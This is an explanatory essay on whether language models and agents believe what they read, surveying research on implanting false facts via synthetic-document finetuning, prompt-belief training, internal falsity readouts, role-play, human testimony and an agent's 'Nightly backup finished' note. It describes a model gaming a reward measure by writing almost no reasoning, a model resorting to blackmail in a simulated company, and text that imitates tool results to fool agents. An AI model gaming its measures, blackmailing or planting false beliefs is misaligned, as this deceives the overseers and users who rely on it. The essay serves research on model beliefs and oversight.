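A model's existing expectations had a large effect on which facts the researchers could implant. Before finetuning, they measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. This is some evidence that the tendencies people call priors behave like priors here, since a fact that starts with a low probability needs more evidence.

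The apparent credibility of the documents mattered much less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and the model absorbed the facts about equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic.

Even when a notice at the top of every document stated that it was synthetic and false, belief fell only for egregious facts. The model easily recognised that such a document was untrustworthy when shown one and asked, so it either didn't apply that judgement during training or absorbed the fact anyway. However, training on conversations in which the model had instructions to pretend that the fact was true prevented belief. When the researchers removed the instructions, the model went back to the truth.

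So a finetuned belief can be deep by these measures and still rest on evidence that no careful reader would accept. It can still be a belief, since people believe things for bad reasons too. But depth is separate from responsiveness to evidence, and an agent that reads notes needs responsiveness at least as much as depth.

### Naming the source

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tests belief with a "belief rate", which counts a response only if it acts on the false fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the written reasoning before it. A response containing "according to the information provided, cakes bake at 450°F" would not count, because it uses the claim without endorsing it.

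By this standard, an ordinary model hardly believes its prompt. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its system prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They finetuned it on synthetic documents about many false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in the prompt, and tested it on facts that were not in the training documents.

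| Model | Belief rate on new facts, simple questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 |
| After training on 100 facts | 0.65 |
| After training on 10,000 facts | 0.86 |

The trained model's reasoning reads quite differently from reasoning that uses phrases like "the provided facts say". One prompt contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model wrote that it remembered Apple being founded in 1995, assumed the current year was 2023 and answered 28. When the prompt contained the claim that Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine, the model supplied a name for the studio and a town.

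The belief was still shallower than one produced by finetuning on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a claim was accurate, then questioned its answer, and finally told it that authoritative references said the opposite. The trained model asserted the false fact from start to finish in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. A conversation counted only if the model endorsed the fact at the start, so the 0.6% doesn't show how often the original model gave way when challenged, as opposed to rejecting the fact immediately.

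Results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are a further reason for caution. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of new ones, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it kept mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the model was mostly following the prompt rather than believing it.

Naming the source of a claim is a good sign that a model doesn't believe it if the model could have learned it elsewhere, but a poor sign if the context is the only possible source. A person who knows when Apple was founded simply says 1976, and it would be odd to add "according to my instructions". But an agent could only have learned about last night's backup from its context, so "According to the log, the backup finished, so I'll delete the old files" both names a source and expresses a belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that models cited the prompt most for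 events after the end of their training data. The paper counts these citations as failures, which makes sense for its purpose, but citing the source is accurate when the model couldn't otherwise have known about the event.

What an agent says after mentioning a source is a more useful sign of whether it accepts a claim than the mention itself. An agent that writes "the note says the backup finished, but nobody has confirmed it" is withholding commitment. If it writes "the note says the backup finished, so the files are safe to delete", it is relying on the claim, even though it still attributes it to the note.

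### An internal sign of disbelief

A model could also stop naming its source without believing the fact any more than before, so Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief in its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a middle layer make the model more likely to produce. For each token and layer, they counted how many of the ten strongest words came from a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", then averaged the counts.

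The table gives the results at the moment when the model had just finished reading the fact in its prompt.

| Model and fact | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Model finetuned on one false fact, reading that fact | 0.006 |
| Model finetuned on one false fact, reading a different false fact | 0.324 |
| Model trained to believe its prompt, true fact | 0.010 |
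| Model trained to believe its prompt, false fact | 0.013 |

The original model evidently registers that the prompted fact is false before it starts to answer, even when it then uses that fact. This is the best evidence that an ordinary model can follow a prompted fact without believing it. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* also supports this conclusion. When a user states something false and asks only what the user believes, models tend to check the claim against the facts instead. Telling them not to do this raised their accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%.

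After the training, the falsity words nearly disappeared. The result held when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, so it wasn't just that the training had changed the activations too much for the old lens to work. It is harder to rule out that the trained models had stopped assessing whether their prompts were true, which would produce few falsity words even if they didn't believe the claims. When false statements were put in the system prompt without the special marking, the count was 1.74 for the original model and about 0.3 for the trained ones, so the training had also reduced the signs of disbelief for text it was never meant to affect.

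Implanting beliefs in a model can make it more inclined to think that invented things are real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models about invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model put the probability that they were real at 0.008 on average. Models finetuned on one unrelated false fact put it at 0.343, and the model trained to believe its prompt put it at 0.116. All of the models remained confident that real things were real.

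### When training targets the measure

Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour. They rewarded it for acting on a false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose further, but it became harder to interpret because it measures almost exactly the behaviour they had rewarded.

Bayes' rule shows why rewarding a model for leaving out the source of a prompted fact can make that omission useless as evidence of belief. Suppose a model that believes the fact leaves out the source 90% of the time, and one that is only following the prompt leaves it out 10% of the time. The omission then multiplies the odds of belief by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If training rewards the omission, and the model that is only following the prompt learns to leave out the source 90% of the time too, the multiplier falls to 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, and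 the omission is no longer evidence either way. These figures are invented, but something similar happened in some of the early training runs. In one, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 after learning to write almost no reasoning, which left little chance of catching it mentioning the prompt.

The falsity readout is more trustworthy here because the reward did not depend on it. The readout stayed low after the reinforcement learning. The resulting model was less likely to keep asserting facts with a higher readout through the two rounds of pushback (a rank correlation of −0.37), as one would expect if the readout detects doubt. Before the reinforcement learning, however, the correlation was close to zero, so the readout did not predict which facts the model would keep asserting.

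Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, where behaviour is hard to interpret. In a simulated company, telling the 27B model that the deployment was real did not clearly change how often it resorted to blackmail. This limit matters for agents because most of what an agent needs to know from its context is about its own situation, such as the state of the server it is working on.

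### Britannica, Reddit and the user

An agent that treats a note as evidence should take its source into account. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They added a false answer, attributed it to either Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post, and tracked the correct and false answers inside the model as it reasoned.

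To do this, they copied the model's activations at many layers and tokens into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. The "belief dominance" of an answer is the share of points at which it was present. If Paris was present at 50 of 100 points and New York at 30, the difference would be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A negative difference means the false answer dominated.

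| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer, from Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False answer, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

These are medians over 300 questions. The false answer was stronger when it came from Britannica, by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. In this respect, the models seem to treat a claim in the context more appropriately than a document in training, where the credibility of the source made little difference.

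The dominant answer also affected what the model did. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer that a model had not chosen, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67 to 85% of cases in these two models, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures include cases in which the preference moved but the final answer stayed the same.

The paper defines a belief as whatever representation guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Changing the instruction from "trust your own knowledge" to "trust the user" shifted the difference by 0.48 in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama, at least twice as much as changing the source did. The definition matters here because an instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about a fact such as the capital of France. If a state responds more to instructions than to evidence, it at least partly reflects acceptance.

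The effect of instructions on Llama also supports this reading. Instructions mattered most in high-conflict cases, where both answers were strongly present in the model at once. When told to trust the user, Llama adopted the false answer in 53% of high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 7% and 11%, respectively. A person who accepts a premise for the sake of a task would behave similarly, keeping track of both answers and using whichever one the task called for.

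### Acceptance, role-play or weak belief?

Role-play is another explanation for how models respond to facts they were given only in a prompt, and it can be very hard to distinguish from belief. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B was told to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on four measures of belief from earlier work, and nearly as well when the prompt added that it had just been finetuned on something false. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend, but it did poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The wording may explain the difference, because their challenge asked what the model actually believed, which invites it to stop pretending.

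Role-play can also change what a probe detects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a script in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, a probe that had separated true from false answers gave the reverse result on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading flipped back and forth as the model took each side. The reading changed much less after an openly fictional story.

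Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adopting a role rather than changing its beliefs. If so, role adoption may also explain why a standard probe classified prompted facts as true in the work on belief depth. This explanation fits finetuned facts less well, because no prompt sets up a role during testing, and because training a model to pretend did not produce the same effect.

The forum post proposes using harm to tell role-play from belief, on the theory that a model will stop pretending rather than hurt someone. Its author tried to implant the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then posed as a user about to drink some. No method made the model go along with this often, and instructing it to pretend had the highest rate, at 20%. A commenter suspected that the finetuned model had not learned the claim well. The author also found that another model, R1, produced harmful answers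 in a scenario it had described as fictional, so harm doesn't reliably end role-play.

Some changes caused by context look more like weak belief. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read long political texts without giving them a role or a premise to accept, or asking them to adopt any position. Afterwards, Grok 4 gave a different answer to 27.2% of questions about political issues, and its choice of tools in related tasks changed in 23.3% of cases. But the questions concerned opinions rather than facts, and stated views and actions did not always change together. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated views changed in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, while for Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

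Suppose an agent reads "Nightly backup finished." and starts deleting old files. An engineer could change one thing at a time and see how the agent responds. Under each of the three explanations, she would expect roughly the following results.

| Change | Acceptance | Role-play | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shows that the note comes from an unreliable script | May keep the premise if the task calls for it | Continues if the script of the role calls for it | Becomes less confident |
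| The files become irreplaceable, with the same evidence | Stops taking the backup for granted | Continues while the role lasts | Keeps the same confidence but may check |
| She ends the task and asks what really happened | Drops the premise | Drops the role | Still answers that the backup probably finished |

No single row is decisive. An agent might drop a weak belief just because the engineer's question sounded sceptical, so she should ask it neutrally. A cautious character in a role-play would also check before deleting irreplaceable files. But if an agent became less confident when the source was less reliable, kept its confidence when only the stakes changed, and gave the same answer after the task ended, it would be hard to describe it as merely accepting or acting out the premise.

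When a prompt states a fact that contradicts a model's training, the evidence favours acceptance or role-play over belief. The original Qwen model named the prompt as its source and showed internal signs of disbelief while it used the fact. In Gemma and Llama, instructions had more influence than the credibility of the source. However, Britannica had more influence than Reddit, which is the main sign that something closer to belief is also involved.

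Unlike the claim that New York is the capital of France, the backup note contradicts nothing in the agent's weights. The agent has no reason to register the note as false, and it could accurately name the note as its source. Weak belief is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the note than for the claim about France. An engineer could test for weak belief by giving copies of the agent the same note, instructions and files, but telling some that a colleague had checked the backup and others that a script always prints the note. If only the first group relies on the note, the agent is treating it as evidence.

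## How does an agent's position differ from a person's when information is unverified?

A system administrator who finds the note "Nightly backup finished" on her first day starts from roughly the same position as the agent, because she doesn't know who wrote it or how they knew. People read and hear unverified statements all day. Philosophers have long disagreed about when people should believe such statements, and psychologists about whether people can avoid believing them.

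### When testimony justifies belief

Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony. David Hume argued in 1748 that we are entitled to rely on testimony only because we have observed that people usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match their reports. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764, arguing that nature had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes Reid's remark that even with the greatest liars, "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". Reid thought that children believe everything until they meet with deceit, and that adults keep much of the same tendency. Modern philosophers usually treat Hume as the founder of reductionism and Reid as the founder of the opposing camp, anti-reductionism, as O'Brien (2020) explains in *Humeanism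 and the epistemology of testimony*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a statement only if she has no good reason to doubt it and has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think it reliable. Non-reductionists require only that she have no good reason to doubt it. On Reid's non-reductionist view, the administrator may therefore believe the note unless something counts against it, while on Hume's reductionist view she first needs to know something about how notes get written at this company.

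Critics of Hume's view object that hardly anyone has checked enough testimony to know it is generally reliable. I might confirm what Alice said by asking Bill, but then I need a reason to trust Bill. Some reductionists answer that we only need reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. That still seems too strict for a three-year-old listening to her parents, or for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. Critics of Reid's view object that it permits gullibility. In one example, aliens drop a notebook in which they appear to have written, in English, that tigers ate some of their friends. It would be strange to believe this report with no evidence for or against it. Some philosophers compromise by requiring positive reasons from adults but not from small children.

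The note about the backup is a little like the alien notebook, because its reader doesn't know the writer or the writer's habits. The most likely problem with the note is carelessness, so Reid's remark about liars doesn't help much. For example, a session could, without lying, have started the backup and written "finished" before waiting for it to complete.

Hume's requirement is unusually hard for a language model to meet, because what it learned in training about the reliability of notes came mostly from text that people wrote, which is also testimony. But if the agent's queries to the backup system count as something other than testimony, the agent could compare the last thirty notes with the system's records and find out how often the notes were right, which is the kind of evidence Hume wanted.

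### Does understanding a statement mean accepting it?

The argument between Hume and Reid assumes that people can choose to withhold belief. Spinoza doubted this. He thought that people accept every idea as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards, whereas Descartes thought that they can understand an idea first and judge it later. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two views to libraries. In Descartes' library, fiction gets a red tag and nonfiction a blue one, so an untagged book is one nobody has read yet. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads it. To test which view is right, an experimenter has to interrupt people before they finish assessing an idea.

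Thirty-five students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which they thought defined Hopi words. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they had to identify which sentences had been true and which false.

| | Identified correctly | Mistaken for the opposite |
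|---|---|---|
| True, not interrupted | 55% | 22% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% |
| False, not interrupted | 55% | 21% |
| False, interrupted | 35% | 33% |

Interruption made the students worse at remembering that a sentence was false but not at remembering that it was true, as Spinoza's view predicts. A general habit of answering "true" doesn't easily explain this, because the students more often guessed "false" about sentences they had never seen. But each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the increase in false sentences mistaken for true fell just short of statistical significance.

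Gilbert and two colleagues later tested, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), whether people also act on claims they have failed to reject. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe it, participants played the role of a judge and read crime reports that showed true statements in black and false ones in red. Distracted participants recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when the false details excused it. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that the false details were functioning as beliefs, because people reasoned from them.

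More recent evidence supports the same view. In three preregistered experiments, *Illusory implications* found that seeing a claim in passing affected how people rated related claims. One claim people saw was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it took place during the world wars. Ratings went down as well as up, depending on what the earlier claim implied, whereas familiarity alone should only have raised them.

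The main evidence against Gilbert concerns how much people learn from finding out that a statement is false. Learning that George does not own a television tells us something about him, while learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells us almost nothing, since it could be anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) showed 20 students 48 statements about people in photographs. Interruption made the students misremember false statements as true only when knowing that a statement was false told them little. In a second experiment, 16 students read statements such as that a man thinks things turn out for the best, then decided whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. They recognised words that fitted the statement faster if they knew it was true than if they did not yet know whether it was true. If they had believed each statement on reading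 it, there should have been no difference.

The apparent bias towards belief may also come from the answers people are allowed to give. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found it when people had to answer "true" or "false", but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016) explain that the participants had to press a button as soon as a statement began and keep updating their answer, so the experiment would have detected even a brief early belief. Background knowledge also matters. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false*, people quickly recognise "soft soap is edible" as false even when distracted.

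On balance, the later work supports Descartes. People can understand a statement without deciding whether it is true, though distraction makes this harder and stray claims can still affect what they infer. The administrator is fairly well placed to leave the note's truth open, because its falsity would be highly informative, since there might then be no copy of the files. The work on forced choices also points to a risk in testing agents. An agent that must answer "yes" or "no" may seem to believe something that it would otherwise have called unconfirmed.

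### Trust, vigilance and forgotten sources

The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes a less drastic explanation for why people believe most of what they hear, called truth-default theory. People presume that others are honest and usually don't consider that they might be lying. They become suspicious when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a story that conflicts with known facts. The presumption is usually correct because most messages are honest. If 95 of 100 notes are true, a reader who believes them all is right 95 times, while a reader who judges each note from its wording with 55% accuracy is right only 55 times.

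In a 2010 paper on what they call epistemic vigilance, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that communication could not have lasted if listeners believed everything, because speakers would have exploited them. On their account, people therefore check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a message fits what they already believe. How well people do this is disputed. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an objection to reductionism based on evidence that people are poor at detecting false testimony, and lists Sperber among those who argue the opposite.

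Vigilance about sources depends on remembering them, and people often don't. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported in 1951 that readers were at first more persuaded by articles attributed to trustworthy sources than by the same articles attributed to untrustworthy ones. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. Marcia Johnson and others have since argued that memories often don't include their source, so people infer it from clues such as how vivid the memory is. People also forget warnings. *Processing of veracity cues* found that people more often misremembered false-labelled information as true than the reverse. An administrator who reads "Backup finished (unconfirmed)" on Monday may remember on Thursday that the backup finished but forget that this was unconfirmed.

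### The argument from having no senses

*Personal Systems* treats everything in an agent's context as a claim because an agent "has no senses" and cannot immediately verify what it reads. We can spell the argument out as follows:

- A person can check a statement against what she perceives.
- An agent receives everything as text in its context, including the results of its tools.
- It can therefore only compare text with more text.
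- So everything it has to go on is a mere claim.

The premises are roughly true of an agent that only handles text, although *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) points to AI in robots, autonomous vehicles and self-driving laboratories, which take in information in other ways. The word "mere" is the problem, because whether a piece of text is good evidence depends on what caused it, not on the fact that it is text. The reading on a digital thermometer is also text, and it can be good evidence of the temperature because the temperature causes it.

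The administrator's senses give her little advantage here. She can see whether the server is switched on, but to check whether a backup is complete, she would have to type a command and read the result, as the agent does. Most of what people know is similarly beyond their own senses. Diller argues that even perceptual knowledge depends on testimony, because we need language to form judgements about what we see, and we learn language from other people.

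A tool result can be both a claim and verification, because one claim can verify another if it depends on the backup in a way that the other does not. In the earlier example, the agent's degree of belief that the backup finished was 0.967 after reading the note, or odds of about 29 to 1. Suppose that, whatever the note reads, a query returns "complete" with probability 0.99 if the backup finished and 0.02 if it did not. A result of "complete" multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.02, or about 50, which raises the degree of belief to 0.999. An error instead multiplies those same odds by 0.01 / 0.98, which lowers the degree of belief to about 0.23.

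Now suppose the query only looks up a status file, and the careless session wrote "complete" in that file whenever it wrote "finished" in the note. Given the note, the result would be the same whether or not the backup had finished, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the agent's probability stays at 0.967. An agent that doesn't know where a tool gets its answer can't tell these cases apart, but neither can a person who uses the same tool.

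Some checks depend less on anyone's report. The agent could restore a few files from the backup and run code that compares them with the originals byte by byte. If they match, those files are safe, whatever the note and the status file contain. The agent still relies on the programs that restore and compare the files, much as a chemist relies on her scales. *Personal Systems* recognises that tool calls make an agent's knowledge easier to correct, so its argument supports caution about unchecked text, not the conclusion that checking is impossible.

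### Where the agent is worse placed, and where it is better

An agent has a harder time telling its sources apart than a person does. A person hears a colleague's voice, sees a terminal window and remembers typing a command, and these are hard to confuse. A model receives a single sequence of tokens. The software adds markers to show where a user's message ends and a tool result begins, and training makes the model respond to them. But a web page or a file can contain text that imitates a tool result. If this fools the agent, it will have checked one unverified claim against another. People fall for forged emails for similar reasons, though they can often phone the supposed sender to check.

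The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool results. It also says that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

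Authority and credibility are separate matters. Suppose a file reads "Backup finished, delete the old folder". Under these rules, the agent shouldn't delete the folder just because the file contains that instruction. But if the user had asked it to free up space and it believed the backup was finished, it could delete the folder without breaking the rules, even if the backup had failed. To avoid that mistake, it also needs some sensitivity to credibility, like the models that gave Britannica more weight than Reddit.

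An agent remembers sources better than a person in some cases and worse in others. While a log entry is still in its context, an agent can quote the exact wording and its position, which few people could do for something they read an hour ago. But a model usually can't trace knowledge in its weights to particular documents. From earlier sessions, it has only what the software saved. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* explains that, on Descartes' view, a memory can be tagged as true, tagged as false or left untagged. The same is true of a line in a notes file. A person who finds an untagged line in her notes may remember that she wrote it in a hurry, but an agent in a later session can't. A record of every action, which *Personal Systems* recommends keeping, could supply the missing history and would be more accurate than most people's memories.

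An administrator who has caught a script printing "finished" after two failed backups will distrust it from then on, and will probably warn her colleagues. An agent that discovers the same thing may forget it by the next morning. It also can't easily take a source's standing in the company into account unless somebody has written it down. But a record or a mistake from one session can reach every other session at once. If a hundred copies of an agent trust the same faulty script, they will probably all delete the wrong files on the same night, whereas a few of a hundred administrators would probably be suspicious.

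People also tend to be careful because they face consequences for their mistakes. An administrator who destroys the only copy of the payroll records will have to explain herself and may lose her job. An agent has no job to lose, and the harm falls on the people who rely on it. Its caution has to come from training, instructions or software that blocks risky commands. A person's slowness is also a safeguard, because a colleague may notice the mistake while she is still deleting files, whereas an agent can delete the whole folder before anyone has read the request.

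The agent's main advantage is that it can do many of its checks quickly. Suppose the administrator receives 200 notes a day and needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, so she has to trust most of them. An agent that needs one second per query could check them all in under four minutes. So a standard objection to Hume, that nobody has the time or resources to confirm what others tell them, often doesn't apply to an agent that has the right tools to check the state of a server. It still applies to claims about history and medicine, where the agent can usually only find more text.

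So Reid's presumption is easier to excuse in a person than in an agent that could have run the query. But an agent that can easily check a claim may not do so. In Pal and colleagues' trivia experiments, some models' decisions to search were almost unrelated to their confidence.

### Keeping track of what someone else believes

After checking a claim, an agent also has to keep track of what the user believes. Suppose the query shows that the backup failed, but the user still thinks it finished. To explain the problem, the agent has to distinguish what happened from what the user thinks happened. People do this easily, but models have had trouble with it.

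*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of questions about knowledge and belief. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief was somebody else's, their accuracy was 80.7%. The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

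Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that models mostly answer the wrong question, rather than lacking an ability as the title of the journal version suggests. They gave ten open-weight models the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 expressions in place of "believe". Averaged over the models, accuracy on true and false statements differed by 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember".

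For "I seriously doubt", the gap was −14 points, so the models did better on false statements, as we should expect if they were checking facts. Someone who writes "I seriously doubt that Paris is in France. Do I seriously doubt it?" does doubt it, but a model that checks the fact finds that the statement is true and answers no. When the statement is false, the same check happens to give the right answer.

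The models' written reasoning also supports this. In one case, Gemma 3 12B identified the wrong pope and the wrong religion in a statement about the First Crusade, and concluded that the user did not suppose it. Another model classed 43% of 9,000 such pieces of reasoning as fact-checking. On false statements, the fact-checking pieces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

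Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking caused the errors by adding an instruction to the prompt that either required fact-checking or told the model that this was not its job. The table shows accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| Vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 62% |
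| Am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| Seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 81% |

An earlier version of this study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, reported a similar effect. Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce fact-checking by internally lowering the models' attention to the statement while they wrote their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, with little loss in its ability to say whether the statements were true. It made little difference in eight of the nine other models and slightly harmed the ninth.

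The instruction had a large effect, but the test somewhat overstates how clear that effect is. The right answer was always yes, so anything that made models say yes more often would have raised their scores. The researchers moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "Yes". They suggest adding questions such as "Do I not believe X?" in future work, which would help. The expression "vaguely remember" is also a doubtful case. In ordinary English, people can only remember what really happened, so a model has some grounds for denying that the user remembers something false.

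The weakness varied widely between models. With no special instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed more than 90% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed only about a third. Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models from the leading companies, or conversations longer than one turn.

For an agent, the same confusion could cause harm even when its facts are right. Suppose it runs the query, finds that the backup failed, and records that the user does not think the backup finished. In the next session, the agent would read this and see no need to warn her, although she is still relying on a backup that doesn't exist.

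## Who holds the belief: the model, the persona or the conversation?

Suppose two copies of an agent run on the same model, with the same weights. One has read the note "Nightly backup finished." The other has read a log that ends with "Backup stopped: disk full." When users ask about last night's backup, the first copy answers that it finished and the second that it failed. An engineer who writes that "the model believes the backup finished" is right about the first conversation and wrong about the second. If she attributes both beliefs to the model, she makes it contradict itself, even though each copy drew a sensible conclusion from what it had read.

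### The weights, the hardware and the conversation

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates for what holds the belief. The most obvious is the model itself, which Chalmers rejects for three reasons. First, a model is an abstract object that can exist without anyone ever running it. Second, beliefs change during a conversation, but the model doesn't. Third, a model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs explains what it does. The third reason is convincing for beliefs about the backup but less so for beliefs about the capital of France, on which nearly all of a model's conversations agree.

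The hardware is a worse candidate. A data centre in New York may process one message in a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argued in 2025 that beliefs belong to the individual conversation. As interpretationists, they assign beliefs to whatever is easiest to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and each copy of the agent is easy to predict on its own. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. He also denies that a conversation's beliefs are merely "as if" beliefs. He thinks beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as geologists accept tectonic plates because the best theory of geology includes them.

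Some services switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. To account for this, Chalmers proposes that the thing we talk to is a thread, a series of runs, each continuing the conversation from the one before. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. With an agent, though, there may be little connecting one session to the next if only a notes file is passed on.

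### Is a transcript enough?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, because only a transcript connects one step of the processing to the next. He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor passes on full notes, they are still different doctors. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two runs of one model respond to a given transcript in the same way. The patient would have much less reason to object if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included.

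Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the transcript connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 sets of these numbers (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). Some of them encode plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model can rebuild almost the same numbers from the transcript, but a different model has to compute its own and might end the line with "habit".

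They conclude that changing the model probably brings a new mind, even mid-conversation. This matters more for the rhyme than for the backup, because the note and the agent's written conclusions are all in the transcript. A new model would probably form the same belief again, but a doubt the agent never wrote down could disappear.

### The characters a model plays

An older answer is that beliefs belong to characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model as a simulator that can play endlessly many characters and has no beliefs of its own. Its example is a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If the model answers that France are the champions, it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from before Argentina's win. That person would believe the answer, but the model doesn't literally believe it.

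They also doubted that a model settles on one character. They compared this to a guessing game in which a chatbot is supposed to have a secret object in mind. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it never chose one. In their view, a model likewise keeps a range of possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows it.

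This account described models that had not been trained on human ratings, and Shanahan and colleagues warned that such training might make the simulator harder to distinguish from its characters. Today's agents have all had such training, much of it meant to produce one character, a helpful assistant. Shanahan's later paper, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), argues that disembodied, mind-like entities deserve serious philosophical treatment.

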